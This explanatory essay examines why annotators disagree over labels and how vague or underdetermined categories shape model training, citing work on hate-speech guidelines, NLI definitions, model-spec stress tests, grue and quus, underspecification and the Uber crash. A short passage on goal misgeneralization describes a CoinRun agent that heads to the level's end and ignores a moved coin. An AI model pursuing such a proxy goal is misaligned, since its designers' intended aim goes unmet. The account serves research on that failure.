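One can find out how much of a disagreement is due to poor information by improving the information and seeing where agreement stops rising. Suppose again that the annotators' cut-offs for a bowl average 12 centimetres with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, but this time the cut-offs don't shift from day to day. The annotators guess the width from a photograph, with a random error. The table shows how many would say "bowl" as the guesses improve.

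| True width | Guesses with a standard deviation of 2 cm | Guesses with a standard deviation of 1 cm | Exact measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 cm | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 13 cm | 67% | 76% | 84% |
| 15 cm | 91% | 98% | over 99% |

Measurement removes nearly all the disagreement about the widest vessel, some of the disagreement about the middle one, and none of the disagreement about the one at the average cut-off. Once everyone has a ruler, a more precise one hardly helps, because the remaining disagreement comes from people using different cut-offs.

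The shop could run this test on its own disputed vessels by improving one thing at a time, such as using sharper photographs or more experienced annotators, and collecting new labels after each change. If agreement climbs towards 100%, the annotators mainly lacked information or skill. If it levels off sooner, and the vessels still in dispute all have similar widths, the category probably has no agreed edge at those widths. Diagnoses of breast biopsies follow this second pattern, with near-agreement on invasive cancer and persistent disagreement about atypia, even among experts.

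A model's performance can also level off as images improve. Krause and colleagues gave their model photographs of increasing resolution and measured how often it scored a randomly chosen eye with retinopathy higher than one without. Using the specialists' consensus grades as the standard, the figure rose from 95.2% to 98.4%, with little gain beyond about 450 by 450 pixels. When they used the specialists' majority grades instead, higher resolution seemed to make only a slight difference. Poor labels can therefore hide the benefit of better images.

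Agreement can also rise for bad reasons, such as annotators following a suggestion. *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2023) reports that, across four image collections, annotators chose a label about 5 to 12 percentage points more often when it was suggested to them. A persuasive colleague in an adjudication meeting might have a similar effect. The shop should therefore collect the new labels from people who work separately and don't see anyone else's answer.

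Even a real plateau shows only that the methods tried so far have stopped helping. In the study by El Sheikh and colleagues, the specialists were still divided 8 to 3 over the first of the ten biopsies after the two meetings. The laboratory then stained the tissue and found a uniform population of abnormal cells, and the specialists agreed that the biopsy showed atypia.

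## Can a stricter definition draw the line?

When people who have every measurement they need still disagree, the shop can settle the matter by choosing a rule and adding it to its guideline: "Call a vessel 8 centimetres high a bowl if it is at least 11.5 centimetres across, and a cup otherwise." The disputed vessel is 12 centimetres across, so it becomes a bowl. The shop needs no more labels to do this, and the new rule doesn't show that the 40 annotators who called the vessel a cup were mistaken.

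A decision like this is a *stipulation*. Usage leaves the cut-off open, so nobody can check whether 11.5 centimetres is the true one, but some cut-offs are better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging a more precise definition by how simple it is, how much existing usage it keeps and how useful it is for further work.

### Children and people under eighteen

Suppose a picture library asks annotators to mark every photograph that shows a child, and its guideline defines a child as a person under eighteen. In ordinary English, childhood has no exact end. The library's rule sets the end at the eighteenth birthday, although nobody has discovered that childhood ends then.

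The rule is simple because a date of birth decides every case. It also stays fairly close to ordinary usage, since babies still count as children and 40-year-olds still don't, though many speakers would hesitate to call a bearded 17-year-old with a full-time job a child. Drawing the line through borderline cases preserves more of ordinary usage than drawing it through clear ones, but reclassifying some clear cases can be worthwhile if it makes the category more useful. Astronomers did this when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto.

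How useful the rule is depends on what the library needs it for. A cut-off that matches the law is very useful for deciding when a parent must consent to a photograph, but nearly useless to a toy company that wants pictures of children playing.

The main problem is that the library still uses the word "child" but no longer means what people ordinarily mean by it. Someone who openly uses a word in a special sense doesn't have to defend the exact cut-off, but also can't use the results to draw conclusions about children in the ordinary sense. Suppose the library announces that 30% of its pictures of children show them at work. Readers may imagine ten-year-olds in factories when most of those pictures show 17-year-olds in cafés.

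Redefining a word also doesn't resolve the original doubt about a borderline case. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a ferry that is a borderline case of "seaworthy". Anyone who calls the ferry borderline admits to not knowing that it is seaworthy. The owner could redefine "seaworthy" to include it, but passengers would have no more reason to board.

A second problem is that the new rule may require information that annotators don't have. A photograph doesn't show anyone's date of birth. If annotators' guesses at age scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of three years, about 37% of them will guess that a 19-year-old is under eighteen. Before the library defined the word, nearly all of them might have agreed that the 19-year-old wasn't a child. So a sharper definition can lower agreement. It replaces absolute borderline cases with relative ones, which the library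 could settle if it had a birth certificate. The library could change the rule to "looks under eighteen", but that would make the rule vague again.

### Asking for a rule or for an opinion

Whether to set a stricter definition depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *prescriptive* guidelines, which ask annotators to apply a given rule, from *descriptive* ones, which ask for their own view. A social media company that wants a program to enforce its policy needs prescriptive guidelines, like the 300 pages for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021. A researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

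Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled every post as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement between two annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
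| The same question about the criteria, with a detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for agreement by chance. The figures for the first group imply that two annotators would agree by chance about 67% of the time, because one of the two labels was much more common than the other. The kappa is therefore (0.739 − 0.674)/(1 − 0.674) ≈ 0.20, which is low despite the raw agreement of 73.9%.

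The short definition didn't reduce disagreement. Annotators who were given it tended to disagree about the same posts as those who gave their personal feelings, so they had probably relied on their own views. The detailed guideline, however, removed most of the disagreement.

This is good evidence that people can apply someone else's rule consistently. But they could also apply an arbitrary rule consistently, so their consistency isn't evidence that this rule identifies hate speech.

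A prescriptive guideline does let people read the rule and object to it. It also makes disagreement easier to act on, because either an annotator has misapplied the guideline or the guideline needs work. With a descriptive guideline, a dissenting label may be a sincere opinion or a mistake. Röttger and colleagues are most critical of datasets whose creators never chose between the two approaches. The labels in such a dataset neither follow one rule consistently nor give a clear picture of people's opinions.

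Prescriptive and descriptive annotation are both hard to do well. Someone has to decide whose belief a prescriptive guideline will encode, and that choice may leave out people the rule affects. A descriptive project needs dozens or hundreds of annotators per item to represent a population. Röttger and colleagues mention one that collected the views of 641 people, but on only 15 texts.

### What follows from a sentence?

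Researchers on natural language inference argued over the same choice in the task's early years. The strict definition comes from logic, where one statement entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is. The researchers who set up the task instead used an informal definition, quoted by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, under which a person reading the first statement would typically infer that the second is most likely true, given ordinary knowledge of language and the world. They admitted that it was "clearly not mature yet".

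It leaves a lot open. "Three dogs on a sidewalk" guarantees that there is more than one dog. But suppose somebody asks Jonah about a restaurant and he answers, "Sauce was tasteless." Most listeners would infer that he didn't like the place, although he could have loved everything except the sauce. Should an annotator label "Jonah disliked the restaurant" as following from his answer?

Annie Zaenen and colleagues argued in 2005 that the task needed a more exact definition, one that limits how much world knowledge annotators may use and separates what a sentence logically guarantees from what a speaker suggests by saying it. Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that the task should feel natural to untrained annotators, and that programs should learn the inferences people actually make. Practical uses often depend on such inferences. If a customer complains that a music player keeps skipping,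 the company's software should conclude that the customer has set it up.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe the trade-off between a precise task that may be impractical and a natural one that may be ill-defined. Researchers never formally settled the dispute, but the large datasets that followed, including SNLI and MNLI, favoured natural judgements over rigorous guidelines.

Manning was at least right about how people read. In *Did It Happen?*, de Marneffe, Manning and Potts extended a collection of labels about whether the events in a text took place. The existing labels were based on word meanings, and the new ones reflected how people interpret a text in practice. They found that context and knowledge of the world significantly influence readers' judgements. But a developer might still want the strict task, for example to check whether a contract guarantees something.

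The choice also affects how to interpret disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave their 50 annotators per pair only brief instructions because they wanted to study people's ordinary inferences. Some of the camps they found may therefore have answered slightly different questions, with one reading strictly and the other loosely. A longer guideline would probably have merged some of the camps, but then the results would have shown how well people follow the guideline.

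*Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* (Kalouli, Hu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme that distinguishes logical inference from common-sense inference. Annotators could then record that Jonah's dislike follows by common sense but not by logic. This should resolve disagreements that arise because annotators read the task in two ways, but not disagreements about how likely something must be before common sense supports it.

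### Definitions that change during labelling

Whoever writes a detailed guideline has to anticipate the items, but people often work out what they mean by a category only while labelling. Someone marking web pages about travel might reject a page about passports, then start accepting such pages after seeing several more. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues call this *concept evolution* in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014).

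Experts also change their labels over time. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) presents figures from nine machine learning experts who labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. They repeated their own labels 81.7% of the time, so the average expert changed about 37. For six of the nine, a statistical test showed that changes in one direction significantly outnumbered changes in the other. Carelessness would produce roughly equal numbers of both, so these six had probably broadened or narrowed their idea of the category.

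Kulesza and colleagues designed a labelling tool that lets people postpone such decisions. Someone looking for pictures of cats can put lions in one group and cat posters in another, name the groups, and later move a whole group from "cat" to "not cat". People who used the tool revised their labels more often than people who used an ordinary tool, and their labels ended up more consistent.

Disagreement between people can expose missing rules in a similar way. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, point out that writing a complete guideline is often impractical even for concepts that seem simple. The usual remedy for inconsistent labels is to screen out bad workers, but this doesn't help if the guideline caused the inconsistency, and it can punish honest people. In their system, workers who disagree about an item explain their labels and sort the disputed items into groups. Whoever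 ordered the labels can then decide how to label each group. The shop could make one decision about all its mugs without handles instead of holding a vote on each, and could reuse the groups if it later wanted a different boundary.

Standards also shift when people judge a language model's output. For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners assess a program that picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets. The participants graded the outputs as good or bad and chose criteria for software to check automatically. Five wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria.

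Every participant had a rule against hashtags in the output, for example, but they didn't all mean the same thing by it. When a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the program to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade some before they knew what their criteria were. One said afterwards that the tool should make everybody look at 20 examples first.

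Revising a definition doesn't always improve it. Two participants first required every entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing that the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most were. The new standard may be more sensible, or they may have loosened it to suit the program. One of the two also twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to match their earlier grades. This kept the labels consistent but made them a less accurate record of what the grader thought.

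The participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the criteria depended on the outputs, and a new model or instruction would produce different outputs. They compare the situation to a court, where new cases keep arriving and the standard is never fully settled.

More data helps here in a way that it didn't when the shop was only counting votes, because people can notice a question they hadn't considered when they see a new item. Suppose one vessel in 200 has a pouring spout, and the shop's guideline doesn't mention spouts. Someone who looks through 100 vessels has a 61% chance of seeing no spout (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). After 1,000 vessels, the chance is under 1%. If the first 100 have no spouts, another thousand labels for those vessels won't reveal the gap in the guideline. Once someone finds a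 spouted vessel, the shop still has to decide whether it is a bowl. After that decision, more spouted vessels add little.

Each decision can also put earlier labels out of date. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each item, since this link is normally lost. With such a record, a shop that changed its rule about handles could recheck only the labels that depended on it, instead of all 10,000.

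### No vehicles in the park

A rule about centimetres is unusually easy to apply, because most rules rely on words that are themselves vague. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the famous example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly excludes cars, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. The park authority could define a vehicle as a wheeled device that carries a person, but this would cover wheelchairs and prams, and the wording of any exceptions for them would have borderline cases of its own. Hart also stressed that nobody who writes a rule can foresee every case, a feature of rules that he called *open texture*.

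Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied with a case where the word clearly applies but it's unclear whether the rule does. Some people want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the people who wrote the rule probably didn't mean to keep out memorials. So "Is it a vehicle?" and "Does it break the rule?" can have different answers, even if the rule seems to make them the same question.

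Balagopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*, found that annotators also treat such questions differently. Some annotators looked at photographs of dogs and answered factual questions, such as whether a dog seemed aggressive. Others read an apartment building's rule against aggressive dogs and judged whether each dog broke it. A dog that seems aggressive should break the rule, but the first group's answers implied more violations than the second group found. Models trained on the factual answers were also harsher, predicting violations where people who knew the rule saw none.

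Splitting a vague rule into factual questions may make agreement easier, but the answers can produce a stricter rule than the one people would apply. The difference alone doesn't show which group judged the dogs correctly. People who know that their answer could make somebody lose their home may sensibly ask for clearer evidence, or they may just be reluctant to enforce the rule. But if a program will judge violations, its developers should at least collect some labels from people who are judging violations.

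### Stress tests for written specifications

Companies that develop language models have to write rules for far more kinds of situations than a park authority does. A *model specification* describes how a company wants its models to behave, and developers use it to shape their training. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for situations that these specifications leave unsettled.

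They started from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that brought the two values into conflict, along with versions in which the user clearly favored one value. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by half.

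Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposed a value) to 6 (strongly favoured it). Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios.

Models from different companies may disagree simply because their developers want different things. The better test therefore used five OpenAI models and OpenAI's own specification, the only detailed one public at the time. Three models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. All five models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where their answers differed most, compared with only 0.7% of those where their answers were most alike. Zhang and colleagues argue that if the specification permits any good answer, at least one of five such varied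 answers should comply, so a failure by all five suggests a fault in the specification.

The argument is plausible, but an answer also counted as a failure if the judges found it unclear whether the answer complied. Part of the increase may therefore come from cases where the specification was unclear rather than impossible to satisfy. The researchers also designed the requests to cause conflicts, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users run into these problems.

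Some of the problems had little to do with vague words. Under the specification, models should assume that users have good intentions, but they should also restrict dangerous information. These principles can conflict when a request could come from either a researcher or someone planning harm, however precisely OpenAI words each one. A rule about which principle takes priority would help more than a stricter definition. In another case, a user in a dangerous situation asked how to make a weapon for self-defence. All five models refused to explain how to build a firearm, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. The judges found all the answers compliant, so the specification apparently gives no reason to prefer the more helpful ones.

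The judges also often disagreed with one another. Any two gave the same verdict 68% to 77% of the time. Their overall kappa was 0.42, well below the 0.78 that Röttger and colleagues got with a detailed guideline, though those annotators applied it to only one question. None of the judges was always the strictest. Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the specification, not from oversights.

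In one case, a parent who objected to evolution and climate change asked for a home science curriculum that left them out, and the model supplied a detailed one. One judge found no violation, because everything in the curriculum was correct. Another thought that deliberately omitting two well-established theories broke the requirement to be factually accurate. More judges could show which reading is more common, but OpenAI would still have to decide whether an omission can count as an inaccuracy.

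## Do past examples decide unfamiliar cases?

People who write guidelines or label datasets work from the cases they have seen, and eventually they encounter a different one. Suppose the shop's training photographs include no Chinese teacups, which often have no handle. The first one to arrive is new to the model, but nearly everyone already calls it a cup, so labeling it fixes the problem. Now suppose someone invents a vessel that is narrow when it holds tea and spreads out when it holds soup. Nobody has ever had to decide whether this is a cup, a bowl, or a thing that keeps turning from one into the other, so the first annotators to label it will have to make that decision themselves.

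A model can't distinguish these two situations. Both are cases of *underdetermination*, where several rules fit the examples so far but give different answers for the new vessel.

### The missing teacup

Suppose every cup in the shop's 10,000 photographs has a handle and is for drinking, and every bowl has no handle and is for food. A program could learn to tell them apart by the handle or by the vessel's use. Both rules get all 9,000 training photographs right, and the 1,000 test photographs too, because those came from the same pile. Two other rules do equally well. One calls a vessel a cup if it has a handle or is for drinking, and the other only if both are true.

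| Vessel | "Has a handle" | "Is for drinking" | Either | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mug (in the training data) | cup | cup | cup | cup |
| Plain soup bowl (in the training data) | bowl | bowl | bowl | bowl |
| Handleless teacup | bowl | cup | cup | bowl |
| Soup bowl with a handle | cup | bowl | cup | bowl |

If an annotator labels one handleless teacup "cup", the handle rule fails and the drinking rule survives. Another million photographs of mugs and plain bowls would not have separated them. (The "either" rule also survives, and it takes a soup bowl with a handle to eliminate it.)

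Real items differ in far more than two ways. Ten yes-or-no features allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If the training photographs include 200 of these, a rule can give either label to each of the other 824, so 2⁸²⁴ rules (a 249-digit number) fit the data perfectly.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) cites a collection of chest X-rays in which many images of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A program trained on these images can learn to look for the drain, and then do worse on untreated patients.

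### Green, grue and quus

It is hard to say what would make the drinking rule the sensible one, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman's 1955 work on rules shows. A thing is *grue* if someone observes it before 1 January 2030 and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they give different predictions for emeralds first observed in 2030.

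The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is needlessly complicated, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. People who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen" (blue if observed before 2030 and green otherwise), would need a date to define "green", as "grue if observed before 2030, and bleen if not". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the riddle in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) and remarks that people who define their basic concepts "against the grain of the world" shouldn't be surprised if they make wrong predictions. This seems a fair answer for emeralds and perhaps for other natural kinds, but it helps less with cups, since what counts as a cup depends partly on what people do with it.

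Saul Kripke raised a similar doubt about meaning in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All your past sums fit both meanings, so the sceptic asks what fact about you makes 125 the answer that agrees with what you meant. You could recite the rule you learned at school, but the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule too. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) quotes Wittgenstein's statement of the paradox, that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because any course of action can be made to fit the rule. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's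 doubt to language models.

Kripke's doubt is more basic than Goodman's. In Goodman's example, emeralds will have some colour in 2030, and the difficulty is predicting it. Kripke's sceptic asks what would make any answer to a new case correct.

People are disposed to make mistakes, so what they would say is not always what they mean. This is a problem for the reply that you were disposed to say 125 all along. Kripke's answer, on behalf of Wittgenstein, is that other people hold you to a rule. They correct a child who says that 68 + 57 is 5, and they keep correcting as new sums come up. Barman and colleagues point out that a model in testing has no such ongoing correction, only a benchmark, which they call "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases".

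This answer is useful for labelling, whether or not it satisfies the sceptic. Nearly everyone will object if someone calls the handleless teacup a bowl, but people don't yet have a practice of correcting each other about what to call the vessel that changes shape.

Barman and colleagues also tested models on addition. The models were almost perfect on numbers of the same length as those in their training data, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range, but accuracy still collapsed beyond it. Barman and colleagues treat this as what the plus and quus problem predicts. The collapse does show that these models had not learned a general procedure, but the sceptic's argument would apply just as well to a model that never failed, because any record of success is finite. Nobody disputes what the longer sums come to, so, as with the teacup,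 a better model or better training can get them right.

### Giant cats and new kinds of mother

In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture", which Hart later used about legal rules. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, explain that a word has open texture if there could be a case in which neither its established use nor the facts determine whether it applies. Waismann imagined going next door to check that a cat is there. You see it, stroke it and hear it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Was it a cat with extraordinary properties, or a new species?

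Waismann thought this was different from vagueness, which more accurate rules can remedy. The shop's cut-off of 11.5 centimetres settles how wide a bowl must be, but not how to classify a vessel whose width changes from 9 to 14 centimetres over a morning.

Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, traces the idea of open texture to Wittgenstein and criticises Waismann for confusing questions of knowledge with questions of meaning. A zoologist could settle whether the animal next door is a young leopard (a relative borderline case), but perhaps not whether an animal the size of a house is still a cat.

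Waismann's other example was a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. This example is less convincing today, because chemists could check whether the substance is gold by counting its protons. Shapiro and Roberts don't take a side, but they note that many philosophers exempt natural kinds from open texture for this sort of reason.

"Mother" used to be clear in nearly every case, because the woman who produced the egg also carried the child and usually raised it. Reproductive technology made it possible for three different women to do these things, and no amount of research will show which of them is the real mother. Shapiro and Roberts say that a community can settle on one answer, let the word have several senses, or coin new terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". For a dataset, coining new terms means changing the category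 scheme. Examples from before the technology existed can't show which option is best, because in those examples one woman usually fits all the new terms.

### The prince and the cobbler

John Locke imagined a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. Locke thought that the two had swapped bodies, so the prince is now in the cobbler's bed. Materialists reply that the two have swapped psychologies, so the prince is still in the palace but has the cobbler's memories.

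As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents W. V. O. Quine's view, "the same person" could mean "someone with the same body" or "someone with the same memories". Both meanings fit everything people have ever said, and no one has ever met a case where only one of them applies. Introspection doesn't reveal which one you meant either. The encyclopedia concludes that Locke and his opponents should have declined to choose between them.

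This tie is like the one between handles and drinking, because a dataset of a billion people, each labelled with their correct name, would fit both rules. But unlike the handleless teacup, the man in the cobbler's bed has no existing correct label, on Quine's view.

Still, past usage may settle the question. Audiences follow films about body swaps easily, and they generally seem to agree with Locke. If almost everyone would give the same answer, it is odd to insist that their use of "same person" left the matter open. Williamson would add that usage might settle it even if people were divided. But the films may have taught audiences the answer, in which case they are following a recent decision.

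The shop can at least check whether people agree by giving the new vessel to 20 annotators who work separately. If they had no settled answer and chose at random between two labels, 19 or more would agree only about once in 25,000 tries, so that much agreement suggests they have carried over the same rule from familiar vessels. If they split 11 to 9 after examining the vessel, and several say they have never thought about such a thing, further labels will probably record fresh decisions. Agreement can still mislead, because people may all make the same fresh decision if one option is less trouble.

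### Which rule does a learner prefer?

To be useful, a learner must favor some of the rules that fit the data over others. Under two of the four rules in the table, the handleless teacup is a cup, and under the other two it is a bowl. For any combination of features missing from the data, the rules that fit the data split exactly in half in this way. A learner that weighted them equally would therefore be split 50-50 between "cup" and "bowl" on every new kind of vessel.

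Learners therefore need built-in preferences among rules, which researchers call *inductive biases*. This is machine learning's standard reply to Goodman's riddle. It explains how anyone generalises, but not why a model's preferences should match ours. People care what a vessel is for because they drink from cups, but a program that receives only pixels may more easily learn to detect a loop on the side. Lee and colleagues note that ordinary training tends to settle on the most conspicuous feature without exploring alternatives.

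There is some reason to expect people and models to rely on the same features. Both learn about the same world, both do well to prefer features that predict many others, and models learn from text and labels that people produced. But a feature can be useful to a model and mean nothing to us. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) compares "grue" to some features that image models pick up, which people can't understand and which make the models easy to fool.

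Language models generalize from examples partly as people do. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), people and a GPT model saw a few numbers from an unknown set and judged which others belonged to it. The numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64, for example, suggest a rule such as "powers of two", while 16, 23, 19 and 20 suggest an interval such as "numbers near 20". The paper estimated how much weight each learner gave to rules as opposed to intervals. The best estimate of the weight on rules was 0.9 for people and 1 for the model, so the best description of the model's answers used rules alone.

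Training can bring a model's preferences closer to people's. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that a language model tuned on people's answers closely matched how people learn rules about coloured shapes. To check that the model had not just memorised quirks of particular rules, the researchers tuned another copy on 92 of the 112 rules and tested it on the other 20. The useful data here were records of how people generalise, rather than more examples that fit every candidate rule.

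*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) describes the biases of large neural networks as soft preferences, not hard limits on what they can learn. If that is right, a network with a strong preference for cups with handles should still learn to classify handleless teacups as cups if it sees enough of them, though one example might not be enough.

### Fifty models with the same score

Copies of one model trained on the same examples can handle unfamiliar cases differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained a standard image classifier on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies scored 75.9% on average on the usual test, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, the average fell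 to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the usual test did little to predict its score on the corrupted images.

The copies also disagreed more about unfamiliar photographs. Two of them gave different answers to 16% of the ordinary test photographs, but to 51% of those in ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings. Some of this disagreement comes from making more mistakes, since the copies got only 26% of the ObjectNet photographs right and there are many ways to be wrong. The drop of 56 points on pixelated images is far larger than the differences between the copies. Most of the failure therefore came from something all 50 copies had in common, and only a small part came from chance in training.

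D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. Ten copies of a model for diabetic retinopathy differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. In another test, copies of a language model judged how similar two sentences were. Their scores on the main task ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. But when the sentences mentioned a man, a woman or a profession, the correlation between a copy's judgements and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

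These models are old, but the problem still affects how researchers compare models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that if changing only the random start can change a medical imaging model's score, a small lead over a rival is weak evidence that the model's design is better.

### Finding the teacup

A model that tells cups from bowls by their handles will confidently call a handleless teacup a bowl. Active learning that picks the items a model is unsure about would therefore skip the teacup's photograph, even though it is the one that needs a label.

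Lee and colleagues get around this by training several rules at once. Their example is a program that has seen cows on grass and camels on sand, and so could be classifying either the animal or the background. Their method, DivDis, works in two stages:

1. Train one network with two or more outputs, called *heads*. Each head must fit the labelled photographs, but training penalises the heads for giving related answers on a separate set of unlabelled photographs. One head may end up classifying animals and the other backgrounds.
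2. Find the unlabelled photographs on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in a desert. Ask people to label a few of them, and keep the head that gets the most right.

They tested DivDis on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. In the training photographs, waterbirds always appeared against water and landbirds against land. DivDis got 82.4% right on the hardest combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of models. With four labels from the new photographs, it did better than two other methods did with 128 labels.

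DivDis works only if the unlabelled photographs already include some cows in deserts, because otherwise the heads' predictions would not differ. One of the heads must also learn something close to the right rule, which is not guaranteed. On a task with photographs of celebrities, DivDis reached only 55% on the hardest group, while a rival method reached 81% when its designers could use extra labels to adjust it.

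Later work looks for the deciding cases more systematically. *REALITrees* (2026) lists every decision tree that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and uses their disagreements to choose what people should label next. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) picks the example whose label would rule out the most shortcuts. Choosing examples this way can greatly reduce the number of labels needed when the deciding cases are as rare as the shop's vessels with spouts.

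These methods would pick out the vessel that changes shape as readily as the teacup, because rival rules give conflicting labels for each. They can find the right question to ask people, but they don't show whether people already have an answer.

### Coins and concept extrapolation

CoinRun is a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to collect a coin. The coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earn the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers trained a program on levels like this and then moved the coin to the middle. The program usually ignored the coin and went to the end. But when the training coins appeared at random places in only the last fifth of the level, the program learned to find coins anywhere.

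The strongest recent follow-up suggests that more varied training examples can help models learn a rule even when memorisation fits those examples equally well. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), models learned rules about the roles that symbols play in a sequence. In the hardest version, each symbol's role was fixed during training, so memorising the roles worked as well as learning the rule. When the researchers then reversed the roles, models trained on 100 symbols failed, while models trained on a larger vocabulary passed. Presumably, more symbols are harder to memorise, while the rule stays the same.

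This is good evidence that more data can change which rule a model learns, but it worked because the extra variety made the shortcut harder. A greater variety of mugs might make the shortcut easier, since a handle could be the only visible feature they all share. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) sensibly recommends measuring how varied the data are first, and collecting more of the same only if they are varied enough.

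Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, wants programs to do this kind of generalising themselves. He calls this *concept extrapolation*, carrying a concept from the situations where a program learned it into new ones. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues report that their agent solves the coin problem, and conclude that an agent with an underdefined goal can extend it "intelligently and correctly to new situations". "Correctly" has a clear meaning in the coin problem because the designers wanted the agent to get the coin. With the prince and the cobbler, there may be no correct extension, in which case the best a program could do is notice this and ask.

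*Concept Extrapolation* (2023) adds that a measure often stops tracking what people want once someone tries to maximise it. If the shop pays suppliers more for cups and its program identifies cups by their handles, suppliers will start putting handles on bowls. Using a rule can therefore create unfamiliar cases that the rule gets wrong.

### A person pushing a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an automated driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the system classified her in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

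| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
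| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The system detected her in time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, the system discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk unless it had consistently classified and tracked her as a pedestrian.

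The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms. It then sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown, because its design ruled out emergency braking when braking could no longer prevent a crash. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving.

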